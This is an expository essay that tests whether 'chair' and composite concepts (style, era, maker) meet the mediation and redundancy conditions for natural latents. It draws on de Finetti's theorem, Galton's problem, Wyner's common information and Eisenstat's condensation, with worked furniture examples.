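If a trace hardly varies within a kind of object, it is nearly independent of any other trace once the kind is known. Examples are the bare word "chair", the customs heading 9401 and the movements people make when they sit down. These traces are also good evidence that something is a chair or other seat, so they support redundancy as well.

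Traces that vary can still be independent if they vary for unrelated reasons. The people who named line drawings for Antal and de Almeida sometimes gave the same drawing different names, which its shape can't explain. If shop assistants also differ in their choice of "seat" or "chair" out of habit, the word will vary without helping to predict the price.

The table gives rough expectations for several pairs of traces when the kind is "chair".

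| Pair of traces | Expected dependence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bare word "chair" and price | None | The word is the same for every chair |
| Sitting movements and customs subheading | Very small | People sit on wooden and metal chairs in much the same way |
| An assistant's habitual word and price | Small | Habit and price have different causes, unless expensive shops train their staff to use grander words |
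| Country of origin and price | Moderate | Countries make versions of different quality |
| "Armchair" or "chair" and shape | Large | The name describes the shape |
| Customs subheading and legs | Large | Both depend on the material of the frame |

Price is the trace least likely to be independent of the others. It depends on upholstery, timber, origin, transport, duty and almost anything else that costs the maker money or attracts a buyer. The traces most likely to be independent of price are those that cost nothing to change, such as the language of the catalogue. But even language would be related to price if a factory sent its better chairs to countries where people could pay more.

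## Does the category pass if the traces are whole collections of objects?

Nearly every failure of mediation so far has been between traces of the same object, such as a chair's legs and its price. Wentworth and Lorell's claim about the general properties of dogs avoids these failures because its observables are large random collections of dogs. The theorems in *Natural Latents* allow this because they put no limit on what an observable can be.

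Suppose that a whole country's chairs resemble the dealer's stock, so that 41% have turned legs and a low price, 41% have tubular legs and a high price, and each mixed combination makes up 9%. Someone draws 1,000 chairs at random, then another 1,000. Legs and price share 0.320 bits, as before. But if we know the four percentages, the first collection doesn't help us predict the second. Each collection is now a single observable, so the link between legs and price lies inside it, and mediation concerns only the links between observables.

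For this to work, the latent has to include how often features occur together. Suppose we knew only that half of all chairs have turned legs and half are cheap, and thought it equally likely that the two features were linked as in the dealer's shop or completely unrelated. We could learn which was true from the first collection and would then know what to expect in the second, so the two collections would share almost exactly 1 bit of information. A list of separate averages therefore doesn't mediate between the collections, but a full table of combinations does.

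Redundancy also holds approximately for the collections. In a random collection of 1,000 chairs, the estimate of a 41% share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so either collection gives nearly the same table.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The independence of the collections comes from a symmetry called exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Chairs drawn at random are exchangeable, since two armchairs followed by a plain chair are as likely as a plain chair followed by two armchairs. Exchangeable draws can still be correlated. If we don't know how common armchairs are, three in a row should make us expect a fourth.

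The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless sequence of yes-or-no variables is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent draws from a fixed distribution. For n chairs, of which s have arms,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

Here θ is the share of armchairs in the population, and μ describes our uncertainty about it. Given θ, the draws are independent, so θ mediates between any two collections. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to variables with many possible values, which covers chairs with several features. The latent then consists of the share of chairs that have each combination of features.

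Anyone who thinks the order of the chairs is irrelevant is therefore committed to a latent that mediates between collections, whether or not they believe that chairs have a common essence or a common cause.

The theorem does require an infinite sequence of draws. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2023) gives a counterexample that amounts to a shop with one armchair and one plain chair, which an assistant brings out in either order with equal probability. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but the first chair determines the second. No value of θ could produce this, because two armchairs never appear, which requires θ² = 0, and neither do two plain chairs, which requires (1 − θ)² = 0.

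The problem shrinks as the stock grows. Suppose we know that half of a stock of 10,000 chairs have arms, and we draw two collections of 1,000. An extra armchair in the first leaves one fewer for the second, so the numbers of armchairs have a correlation of −1/9, which is about 0.009 bits of shared information. Berta and colleagues prove a general limit. The distribution of k draws from an exchangeable sequence of n has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most

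k(k − 1) / (2(n − k + 1)) · H(X₁)

bits from a distribution in which the draws are exactly independent given a latent. H(X₁) is the entropy of a single chair's recorded features. For two collections of 1,000 from a billion chairs, with ten yes-or-no features each, the limit is 0.02 bits.

### A latent too large to remember

The defence works for random collections, but its latent is now a description of the whole population of chairs rather than the answer to "is this a chair?" With ten yes-or-no features, that description consists of 1,023 separate proportions, and with thirty, more than a billion.

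A collection of 1,000 chairs is too small to estimate the proportion of every combination of features. Even with ten yes-or-no features, it has only about one chair per possible combination. Redundancy therefore holds only for coarser statistics, such as the share of each style. If the latent includes only those, the collections can still be dependent through finer details, because finding an unusual combination in the first makes it slightly more likely in the second.

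A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that even the average of a realistic sample isn't a natural latent when a few extreme values dominate the distribution. A single chair that sold for £1 million would raise the average price in its collection by about £1,000 and leave the other collection's average unchanged. The median price would be safer.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the latent is large. The typical dog genome alone takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, so nobody carries all the general properties of dogs in their head. They think that people nevertheless model most dogs as roughly independent given these properties, without knowing what most of them are. They say it is an open research question why this should be useful.

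Whether the object in front of a buyer is a chair remains a separate variable, which still has to satisfy mediation and redundancy over that object's own features. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) checked both conditions on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. They ran the same clustering algorithm twice from different starting points.

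Redundancy held fairly well, since ignoring one measurement lost at most 0.18 bits of information about a flower's cluster. The two runs also largely agreed. Each set of labels had about 1.57 bits of entropy, and knowing one set left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other.

The mediation error was exactly zero only because the model was built that way, as in latent class analysis. But among the 50 real *Iris virginica* flowers in the data, sepal length and petal length have a correlation of about 0.86. A model of chairs could likewise have zero mediation error while the legs and prices of real chairs stayed correlated.

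### Would any category pass?

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's posts objected that all their examples seemed to use the same standard construction, in which the observables, once the latent is known, are independent draws from one distribution or bundles of such draws. The reader asked for an interesting example that didn't use it, and wondered whether the work that followed de Finetti might help. But the reader also noted that de Finetti's theorem derives conditional independence from a symmetry, while Wentworth and Lorell derive one conditional independence from another.

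The authors replied that conditional independence alone does little for their purposes, and that the interesting results come from combining it with redundancy. They also accepted a correction that mediation doesn't require identical distributions. Two coins with different biases can qualify if each bias determines the other.

This is a good defence of the theorems, because redundancy is often hard to satisfy, as with three flips of a biased coin. But with large random collections, redundancy is almost as easy to satisfy as mediation. For example, if an invented category contains chairs, teapots and left shoes, two random collections of 1,000 objects are independent given the make-up of the category, and either one is enough to estimate its main proportions to within a couple of percentage points.

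Another reader argued that a method for finding concepts should find "tree" in a thousand examples of trees, but nothing in a pile of equal parts car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. But large random collections from that pile would satisfy both conditions, so "chair" satisfying them is very weak evidence that it is a good category.

The test is harder to pass when each trace is a single object. One chair provides a good deal of information about other chairs, such as the usual seat height, whereas a car tyre provides almost none about wallpaper. But one chair isn't enough to determine what share of chairs have turned legs, and chairs are independent of one another only if that share is known. "Chair" therefore fails redundancy, the same difficulty that led Wentworth and Lorell to use large sets of dogs instead of single dogs.

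### Galton's problem

People learn about chairs from the ones they encounter, not from a random sample of the world's chairs. A child sees the ones at home and at school, and a museum's collection may come from a single region. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about language depends on people forming the same concept from different examples, and it requires only that each person's examples be typical. Chairs from one region are often not typical, because their makers copied one another.

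Wentworth and Lorell reply to the problem of closely related dogs that most dogs are nearly independent of most others, so we can choose sets in which relatives don't cause a problem. They expect many such choices to give roughly the same latent. For chairs, random draws from the whole population avoid the problem, however much the makers copied, because the population's proportions already reflect the copying. The reply fails when the collections follow lines of descent.

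Suppose half of a country's workshops descend from a master who used turned legs, half descend from one who used square legs, and every workshop has kept its master's design. Two museums each collect 1,000 chairs from neighbouring valleys, where all the workshops descend from the same master. A visitor knows that half of the country's chairs have turned legs, but not which master taught in these valleys. After seeing the first museum, the visitor knows what legs to expect in the second, so the collections share 1 bit. Larger collections would still share that bit. Redundancy also fails, because either collection alone would suggest that all of the country's chairs have turned legs or that none do, when in fact half do.

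Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures, and took the associations he found as signs of a general course of social development. Francis Galton objected that cultures can also be alike because they borrowed from each other or share an ancestor. *Parasites and politics* reports that he called customs from a common source duplicate copies of the original.

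Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, island nations more than 1,500 kilometres apart. They have similar languages and customs because both inherited them from one Polynesian population. A researcher who counts them as separate cases may be counting the same history twice.

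The same mistake is easy to make with furniture. Imagine twelve workshops, six of which make chairs with turned legs and rush seats, while the other six use square legs and wooden seats. If the workshops had chosen legs and seats independently, a perfect match like this would occur by chance only once in 462 times. But if each group of six copied one master, there were only two independent choices. Any two masters who differed in both features would produce a perfect match, so the match is no evidence that turned legs suit rush seats.

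Real collections show this kind of dependence. Dolbunova, Lucquin and colleagues (2022), in *The transmission of pottery technology among prehistoric European hunter-gatherers*, examined 1,226 pots from 156 sites. Pots tended to be similar in form, decoration and technique at sites less than about 250 to 500 kilometres apart, and dissimilar at sites more than 500 to 700 kilometres apart. The effect was modest, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.16 at 100 kilometres. Food residues, which are evidence of what people cooked in the pots, showed no relation to distance.

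Even when Dolbunova and colleagues held distance constant, sites that made similar pots tended to use them similarly, with a correlation of 0.22, so location alone didn't explain the connection between the traces. If we already know that two sites had pots, comparing the pots can still help us predict whether the sites cooked similarly.

Prehistoric beads show much sharper differences between regions. *Ornaments Reveal Resistance of North European Cultures to the Spread of Farming* compares collections on a scale where a value near 0 means two groups hardly differ and 1 means they are completely distinct. Early Neolithic collections from the Baltic scored 0.09 against older ones from the same area, but 0.92 against Early Neolithic collections of the Danubian tradition. A Baltic collection would therefore be a good guide to later beads from the same area, but a very poor guide to beads in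 general.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

The simplest correction is to give related objects less weight. If a collection has n chairs in groups of m from the same workshop, and chairs from one workshop have a correlation of ρ, its effective size for estimating an average is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 chairs from twenty workshops, with 50 from each and a correlation of 0.2, this gives about 93, so the collection is as informative about chairs in general as 93 chairs drawn independently. But the formula treats the workshops as unrelated, so it would still overstate the information if they all had the same master.

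Another correction is to choose cases that are as unrelated as possible, which is close to Wentworth and Lorell's advice about dogs. The anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White divided about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures and built a standard sample of 186 from these groups. But *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that later work found significant dependence even in this sample. Other researchers have averaged all the countries in each world region, which leaves only six to ten data points.

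Researchers can also keep all the cases and adjust for the connections between them. *From Text to Thought* describes a well-known correlation between the prevalence of disease in a culture and its political conservatism that is no longer significant once researchers control for language family and region.

But crude adjustments often fail. Claessens and colleagues simulated 236 nations with two variables that had no effect on each other, but gave neighbouring nations similar values on both. When this similarity was strong, ordinary regression found a false relationship in up to 77% of simulations. Controlling for latitude, longitude or language family still left false positives in more than half of simulations. They recommend models in which the expected similarity of any two nations depends on how close they are geographically and linguistically. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations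 with such models, half of the estimates became compatible with no association.

The equivalent for the two museums is to find out which master the valleys' workshops descend from. The collections are independent once we know this history of the design, which we can't learn from the category "chair".

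## Does adding style, era and maker restore independence?

In the two museums, the collections become independent once the visitor knows which master the local workshops descended from. In the dealer's shop, legs and price become independent once the buyer knows whether a chair is country or modernist. In both cases the missing information is more specific than "chair". This suggests replacing the kind with a composite latent, which combines the kind with variables such as style, era and maker. One of its values might be "chair, country style, 1820s, from a particular workshop".

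An object's composite value determines its kind, so the new concept keeps all the information in the old one. But a natural latent must satisfy redundancy as well as mediation, so people must also be able to recognise each added variable from a single trace.

### Independence is cheap

Two traces are always independent given some latent, because either trace can serve as that latent. The proof of Theorem 2 in *Natural Latents* relies on this.

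The same is true of any number of traces. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* (Suppes, de Barros and Oas, 1996) presents a theorem that any variables with a joint probability distribution have a hidden variable that makes them independent. For three yes-or-no traces, the hidden variable can have eight values, one for each possible combination. Anyone who knows its value already knows all three traces, so no trace helps them predict another. Suppes and colleagues describe this construction as "purely mathematical", with no physical content of its own.

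It is therefore easy to make a composite latent mediate. If we kept adding variables to "chair", we would eventually have something like a serial number, which would mediate perfectly but be useless as a concept.

Mediation becomes harder if we restrict how the hidden variable can work. Suppes and colleagues also discuss two equally common yes-or-no traces with a hidden variable that always makes both equally likely. Such a variable can make the traces independent only if their correlation is zero or positive. Among the outdoor shop's camping chairs, folding and being light have a correlation of −1/3, so no hidden style that always made both features equally likely could make them independent.

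### What the repair costs

To measure the cost of adding style, it helps to divide the redundancy error into two parts:

H(Λ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₁, X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about the latent after seeing the first trace. The first term on the right is the part the second trace would remove, and the second term is what would remain after seeing both.

The first term has a simple relation to the mediation error. We can count the information that the latent and the first trace together give about the second trace in either order:

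I(X₁; X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

We can also divide up the information that both traces give about the latent:

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

If we solve the first equation for I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and the second for I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), and then add the results, I(Λ; X₂) cancels out:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The sum rule holds for any two traces and any latent. The two redundancy errors, measured as conditional mutual information, add up to the latent's information about the traces, minus the information the traces share, plus the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, their sum is the latent's information about the traces beyond the amount the traces share, so a good composite carries as little extra information as possible.

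Suppose that a chair in the dealer's shop can be identified as a chair from either its legs or its price alone, so we can calculate all the figures for chairs only. The bare kind is the same for every chair, so it has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is 0.320 bits. Adding style reduces the mediation error to zero. But someone who sees only the legs, or only the price, still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the style, because one chair in ten is an exception.

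Together, the legs and price give 0.742 bits of information about the style. By the sum rule, the two redundancy errors add up to 0.742 − 0.320 = 0.422 bits, or 0.211 for each trace. Seeing both traces would still leave the other 0.258 bits of the 0.469.

Adding style therefore removes 0.320 bits of one error and adds 0.422 bits of the other. Both amounts depend on how closely the traces follow the style. With an exception rate of 5%, adding style removes 0.547 bits and adds 0.333. At 30%, it removes only 0.019 bits and adds 0.200, so the dealer would do better to leave style out of the concept.

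The redundancy errors also weaken the guarantee of translation. Suppose Alice's concept is the chair with its style, and Bob has some other latent that mediates exactly between legs and price. Theorem 1 guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.469 + 0.469 = 0.938 bits of uncertainty about the style, which has 1 bit of entropy. If Bob's latent were the legs themselves, it would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the style and none about the bare kind.

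### Two measures of what traces share

Information theorists studied the two ends of this trade-off in the 1970s. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain both in a tutorial. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked for the largest variable that each of two observables determines by itself:

K(X₁; X₂) = max H(Λ), where Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

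This Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant variable, the one we can find by drawing lines between shapes and prices. Two years later, Wyner asked how little information a latent can carry and still mediate exactly:

C(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; Λ), where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

The mutual information always lies between them:

K(X₁; X₂) ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C(X₁; X₂)

The three measures are equal only if the largest redundant variable also mediates, which makes it an exact natural latent. This happens in the warehouse of hammers, armchairs and armless chairs, where each measure is 1.5 bits. There, adding "has arms" to the kind removes the whole mediation error without adding any redundancy error, because shape and price each reveal whether a chair has arms.

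In the dealer's shop, the three measures are 0, 0.320 and 0.742 bits. The first is zero because every combination of legs and price occurs, so the two traces never settle any common fact with certainty. The last comes from a case that Wyner solved, in which two equally balanced yes-or-no variables disagree with probability a. The best mediator is a hidden variable with two values, from which each of the traces differs with probability

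½(1 − √(1 − 2a))

In 18% of the dealer's chairs, the legs and price indicate different styles. This gives ½(1 − 0.8) = 10%, which is the style's exception rate. So no exact mediator between these two traces, whether era, maker or anything else, can have a smaller total redundancy error than style's 0.422 bits.

Wyner's measure also has a practical meaning. Suppose the dealer sends a long list of chairs to two clerks, one who needs only the legs and one who needs only the prices. Encoded without waste, the list takes 1.680 bits per chair. Karakasis and Saad explain that Wyner's measure is the smallest part of such a list that must go to both clerks. Here both clerks would receive the same 0.742 bits per chair, and each would receive another 0.469 bits separately.

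For normally distributed measurements, *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives

C = ½ log₂ ((1 + |ρ|) / (1 − |ρ|))

where ρ is the correlation. Subtracting the mutual information leaves log₂(1 + |ρ|) as the smallest possible total of the redundancy errors for an exact mediator. Among central Nevada's arrow points, basal width and weight have a correlation of 0.80. If they are normally distributed, a composite latent that removed all of their 0.74 shared bits would have redundancy errors of at least 0.85 bits in total. In eastern California, where the correlation is 0.14, it would remove 0.014 bits and add at least 0.19. For a single pair of such measurements, an exact repair removes more than it adds only if the correlation is above about 0.84.

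A composite latent can be worthwhile even if it leaves some correlation unexplained, because explaining only part of the correlation allows much smaller redundancy errors. If a latent reduced the Nevada correlation to 0.30 instead of zero, about 0.07 bits would remain unexplained, but the minimum total redundancy error would fall from 0.85 to 0.47 bits.

### More traces on each side

So far each side has had only one trace, but people usually see more of a chair than its legs, and a shop usually records more than its price. Suppose one bundle contains the legs, back and joints, and the other contains the price, the room where people use the chair and the catalogue that lists it. Each trace has two values and fails to match the style 10% of the time, independently of the other traces. The results for bundles of different sizes are below, in bits.

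| Traces in each bundle | Mediation error of the kind alone | Uncertainty about style after one bundle | Part that the other bundle would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

Larger bundles make the composite better and the bare kind worse. If two of the three physical features point to a country chair, an observer can be 90% sure of the style, and if all three do, almost certain. Each bundle is then a good guide to the style, which makes the composite more redundant. But each bundle is also a good guide to the other, so the bare kind leaves more of the dependence between them unexplained, while the composite's mediation error is zero in every row.

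By Theorem 1, any exact mediator leaves at most 0.275 bits of uncertainty about the style when each bundle has three traces, and at most about 0.09 bits when each has five.

Larger bundles also distinguish a real concept from a mere record of the traces. With one trace on each side, using the legs as the latent leaves no doubt for someone who sees the legs and 0.680 bits of doubt for someone who sees the price, a lower total than the 0.938 bits for style. With three traces on each side, using the whole physical bundle as the latent would leave 1.52 bits of doubt for someone who sees only the other bundle, while the total for style falls to 0.275 bits.

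The advantage disappears if one of the bundles carries no information about style. Suppose the second bundle contains the bare word "chair", the customs heading 9401 and the movements people make when they sit down. None of these depends on style, so the bundles are already independent once the kind is known. Adding style would remove no dependence, and anyone who saw only the second bundle would still have one bit of uncertainty about the style. A bundle with one trace that depends on style and two that don't gives no more information about style than the first trace alone.

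The result can therefore depend on how the traces are bundled. If we treat the six traces as separate observables, the conditional total correlation given the kind is about 2.21 bits, and adding style still reduces it to zero. But strong redundancy now requires each single trace to reveal the style, and each leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. Weak redundancy allows an observer to use the other five traces, which together leave only 0.043 bits.

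### Which variables are worth adding?

Recording era too precisely makes a concept hard to recognise. In the car example, built-in headlights and curved windscreens both spread steadily over eighty years, and the two features share 0.082 bits of information given "car". Adding the exact year would remove all of that shared information, but the year has 6.3 bits of entropy and either feature gives less than 0.3 bits about it, so nobody could recognise the concept from one feature.

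Dividing the eighty years into two halves works nearly as well. Within each half, the two features share only about 0.009 bits, so this division removes roughly nine tenths of the dependence. Either feature alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which half a car comes from. That is still a lot, but observers could reduce it by looking at more parts of the car, as they do with style.

Maker is likely to add the most entropy of the three, since a hundred equally common makers have 6.6 bits. A stamp under the seat might identify the maker, but the price seldom would. If one bundle contains the stamp and nothing in the other identifies the maker, adding the maker gives a large redundancy error for the second bundle. A broader variable, such as the town or the group of related workshops, might explain most of the same correlation and be easier to recognise.

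The information needed to make traces independent can also add up when different variables connect different pairs of traces. Karakasis and Saad describe a general example, adapted here to chairs. Suppose that style, era and maker are independent variables, each with two equally common values. The legs reveal the style and era, the price reveals the style and maker, and the joints reveal the era and maker. Any two of these traces share 1 bit, and knowing the variable they both reveal makes them independent. But making all three traces independent takes all three variables, or 3 bits.

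No single trace determines the whole composite. The legs don't determine the maker, the price doesn't determine the era, and the joints don't determine the style, so the redundancy error is 1 bit for each. Yet any two of the traces together determine everything. The composite therefore passes the weak form of redundancy perfectly and clearly fails the strong form. Karakasis and Saad point out that adding observables never lowers one classical measure, Wyner's, and never raises the other, the Gács–Körner measure.

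*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers some guidance on what to include. Among latents that have the same entropy and are determined by the traces together, both errors are smallest for the one with the largest total of I(Xᵢ; Λ), the information it shares with each trace separately. If a researcher could add either style or workshop, each with four equally common values, the better choice would be the one people can more easily infer from individual traces.

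The essay *Introduction* previews a similar result for normally distributed traces. The best approximate latent reduces each strong correlation to the same low level and ignores any correlation already below it. Suppose that style gives one pair of measurements a correlation of 0.8, era gives another pair 0.5, and maker gives a third pair 0.1. If we can tolerate a correlation of 0.3, the best latent includes information about style and era but none about the maker. Real furniture won't divide neatly into separate pairs, but the result is a reason to doubt that a useful composite will always contain all three variables.

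### Extra variables instead of extra classes

Statisticians face a similar choice in latent class analysis when answers stay correlated within the classes. They usually add more classes. Oberski (2015), in *Beyond the number of classes*, recommends explaining the correlation with another latent variable if it is of interest, and adding a direct effect between the two answers if it is a nuisance.

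He illustrates this with a survey of 9,510 Dutch residents who were eligible to vote. In 2008, 2009 and 2010 they reported whether they had voted in the 2006 election, and in 2011 and 2012 whether they had voted in the 2010 election. Some answers were clearly wrong. In 2008, 87% claimed to have voted in 2006, but official turnout was 80.4%. By 2010, only 81% said they had voted in 2006.

A model with four classes did best on the standard statistical criteria. Three classes had a fairly clear meaning: people who voted in both elections (75% of the sample), in neither (9%), or only in 2010 (6%). The remaining 10% at first said they had voted but became more likely over time to admit that they hadn't. This class mixes how people voted with how they answered questions about it. No class represented people who voted only in 2006.

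Oberski instead used two latent variables, one for voting in each election. He then checked which answers were still correlated and added direct effects for two pairs. He attributed these correlations to people remembering their earlier answers and trying to be consistent. The model fitted the data acceptably, and its variables corresponded to what political scientists wanted to know.

The model's estimates were also plausible. It estimated that about 74% of non-voters in 2006 and 78% in 2010 would admit to not having voted. American studies that checked survey answers against official records had found 72% to 75%. The model estimated turnout at 81% in 2006, close to the official figure. Its estimate for 2010 was 82%, well above the official 75.4%, so the method didn't remove every error in the data.

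Style, era and maker are like the votes in this study, since a buyer might want to know them for their own sake. The link between a photograph and the catalogue text based on it is only a nuisance. If an analyst kept splitting "chair" until the traces were independent, one class might be "oak chairs that look like walnut in their photographs". Modelling a direct effect of the photograph on the text instead would keep that accident out of the concept.

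This makes the composite more defensible, but it also gives the analyst more freedom. Oberski acknowledges that an analyst could mistake an interesting correlation for a nuisance, and that the choice depends on the study's purpose. A survey researcher, for example, might care most about why people answer consistently. An analyst who defends the composite with direct effects should therefore have separate evidence of how the two traces influenced each other, such as knowing that the writer worked from the photograph.

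### A comparison that would test the repair

Nobody appears to have measured both errors for a composite latent on real artifacts. A suitable study would record several traces of the same chairs and compare nested models, each adding one variable to the latent.

| Latent | What a lower mediation error would suggest |
|---|---|
| Kind | This is the baseline |
| Kind and style | Several traces follow the style |
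| Kind, style and era | Traces also changed over time within styles |
| Kind, style, era and maker | Makers also differ in habits, quality or customers |

The traces would need to come in two bundles from separate sources. One could contain measurements of the chair itself, such as the shape of its legs and back, its wood and its joints, and the other could contain the sale price, the buyer's description and the room where people use the chair. The researchers should choose the bundles before seeing the results, since a different grouping could favour either the kind or the composite. They should also include stools, tables and other furniture, because if every object were a chair, any trace would trivially predict the kind.

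Existing data could supply part of this. *Learning Style Compatibility for Furniture* (2018) describes a collection of images from the design website Houzz, including 22,247 of chairs. The accompanying text can include the manufacturer, size, weight, materials and style. *Furnishing Your Room by What You See* (2019) describes about 20,000 pieces of furniture, each with a category, style tags and a preview image of its three-dimensional model. With either collection, researchers would have to judge shape mainly from images and probably find dates and sale prices elsewhere.

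If people assign a style by looking at a chair's legs and back, the style label is partly a record of those traces, so the physical bundle would reveal the style almost by definition. Labelling chairs by a combination of features could also create new correlations between those features, as the rule for camping chairs did. It would be better to take the style from the maker's design records, or at least from people who don't see the traces under test.

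Researchers could instead try to infer the composite from the traces, but they would need many traces. Karakasis and Saad describe Kruskal's condition, which guarantees that only one latent with a given number of values fits the data, apart from how we name its values. For a latent with two values, three yes-or-no traces can be enough. For one with eight values, such as the combinations of two styles, two eras and two makers, the condition requires at least fifteen. Fewer might sometimes work, but using recorded labels would be much safer.

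Small groups are another difficulty. Ten styles, five eras and forty makers give 2,000 combinations, so even 22,247 chairs would leave only about eleven in each on average, too few to tell weak dependence from chance. Most makers work in few styles and eras, so many combinations would be empty and the rest would have more chairs on average, but some would still have only a handful.

The researchers could avoid much of this problem by testing predictions on chairs they had set aside. To estimate the mediation error, they would train one program to predict the second bundle from the latent alone, and another to predict it from the latent and the first bundle. The penalty for each chair is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. The difference between the two programs' average penalties estimates how many bits the bundles still share once the latent is known.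 To estimate the redundancy errors, they would train programs to predict the latent from each bundle separately. These estimates depend on how good the programs are, so the researchers should use the same methods and chairs for every model in the series.

The simplest score is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. For the dealer's chairs with three traces in each bundle, it falls from 0.750 bits to 0.275 bits when we add style. If the score for real chairs also fell when we added style and era but rose when we added the maker, the best of the four concepts would be the chair with its style and era. If the score rose when we added style, the kind alone would be the better compromise, even though its traces were still correlated.

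Reporting the errors separately would also be important, because a composite could reduce the mediation error to nearly zero and still leave several bits of doubt about the maker. That result would show that the added variables explain the traces, but that people seldom recognise those variables from one side of the evidence. If the mediation error remained large even after adding the maker, the researchers would have to look for a missing variable, such as the design brief, or for traces copied from one another.

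## Is the repaired concept one variable or several?

A composite latent treats kind, style, era and maker as a single variable, so recognising the concept means recognising all four at once. But these variables don't all affect the same traces. A chair's maker may cut the joints in a distinctive way and print a name on the invoice, but people sit on the chair as they would on another maker's.

The table shows a simple version of this pattern, leaving out style for now. Price has its own column, so "invoice" here means everything else on the invoice, such as the supplier's name.

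| Variable | Shape | Use | Words | Price | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Era | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Maker | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose there are eight kinds, four eras and sixteen makers, all equally common and independent of one another, and each trace reveals exactly the variables that affect it. A latent that combines all three variables then has 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 bits of entropy. The shape reveals all 9 bits. The price and the catalogue's words each leave 4 bits of uncertainty, about the maker. The invoice leaves 2 bits, about the era, and the use leaves 6, about the era and the maker.

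Strong redundancy, the form that *Natural Latents* uses, therefore fails by up to 6 bits out of 9. More careful records of use wouldn't help, because use never depended on the era or the maker. However, the fused latent satisfies weak redundancy, since any four of the five traces determine all three variables.

### A latent for each group of traces

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, keeps such variables separate. It starts with the variables people want to know about, here the five traces, and allows one latent variable for every group of them. A latent's group is the set of traces it helps determine. Five traces form 31 groups, but most of the latents can be constants that carry no information.

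The latents must be complete, meaning that anyone who knows all the latents for a trace can work out that trace exactly. So a scratch that appears only in the record of a chair's shape goes into a latent for shape alone.

*Condensation*, Abram Demski's 2025 review of the theory, explains the aim with the example of an information desk. The desk has notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A good arrangement keeps the total text fetched small, whatever the guest asks.

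Eisenstat's conditioned score measures this amount in bits. For a set B of traces that someone asks about,

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | Y_⊋A)

where the sum covers every group A that overlaps B. Y_A is the latent for group A, and Y_⊋A stands for all the latents whose groups contain A and at least one other trace. The entropy is conditional because the clerk always fetches those broader notebooks along with the narrower one, which needn't repeat their contents.

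The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the joint entropy of the traces in B, because the latents determine those traces. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this lower bound for every B.

The table gives the scores for the furniture, in bits, under three arrangements. In the "kind only" column, the kind is the only shared latent, and each trace has a private latent for everything else.

| Question about | Minimum | Kind only | Fused latent | Separate latents |
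|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Price | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Words and price | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Shape and invoice | 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| All five traces | 9 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

If the kind is the only shared latent, words and price each need their own copy of the era. A question about both then takes 2 bits more than necessary, which is exactly the kind's mediation error for that pair. The fused latent uses 6 bits more than necessary for a question about use, which is its redundancy error for that trace. The score measures both errors on the same scale, and only the separate latents avoid both.

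Which group a latent belongs to also matters. If someone assigned the era to words and price alone, the shape would need its own copy of the era, and a question about shape and price would take 11 bits instead of 9.

We can now add style back. If it affects shape, words and price, it has the same group of traces as era. Condensation allows only one latent per group, so style and era become a single variable. They would be separate variables if the shop recorded a trace that depends on only one of them, such as the machine-made screws in a Victorian chair of the Queen Anne style, which reveal the era but not the style. The number of variables in the concept therefore depends partly on how finely people divide the evidence.

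### When the score is perfect

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each latent must be recoverable from any single trace in its group, which is strong redundancy applied group by group. Second, the latents may depend on one another only through latents with larger groups. For the furniture, the second condition means era and maker must be independent once the kind is known.

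Real workshops open and close, so the independence of maker and era is doubtful. Suppose each of the sixteen makers worked in only one of the four eras. The invoice names the maker, so it would also reveal the era. The era would belong to the group of shape, words, price and invoice, and the maker latent would need only 2 bits to pick out one of the era's four workshops. This arrangement is again perfect, but the three variables now form a hierarchy.

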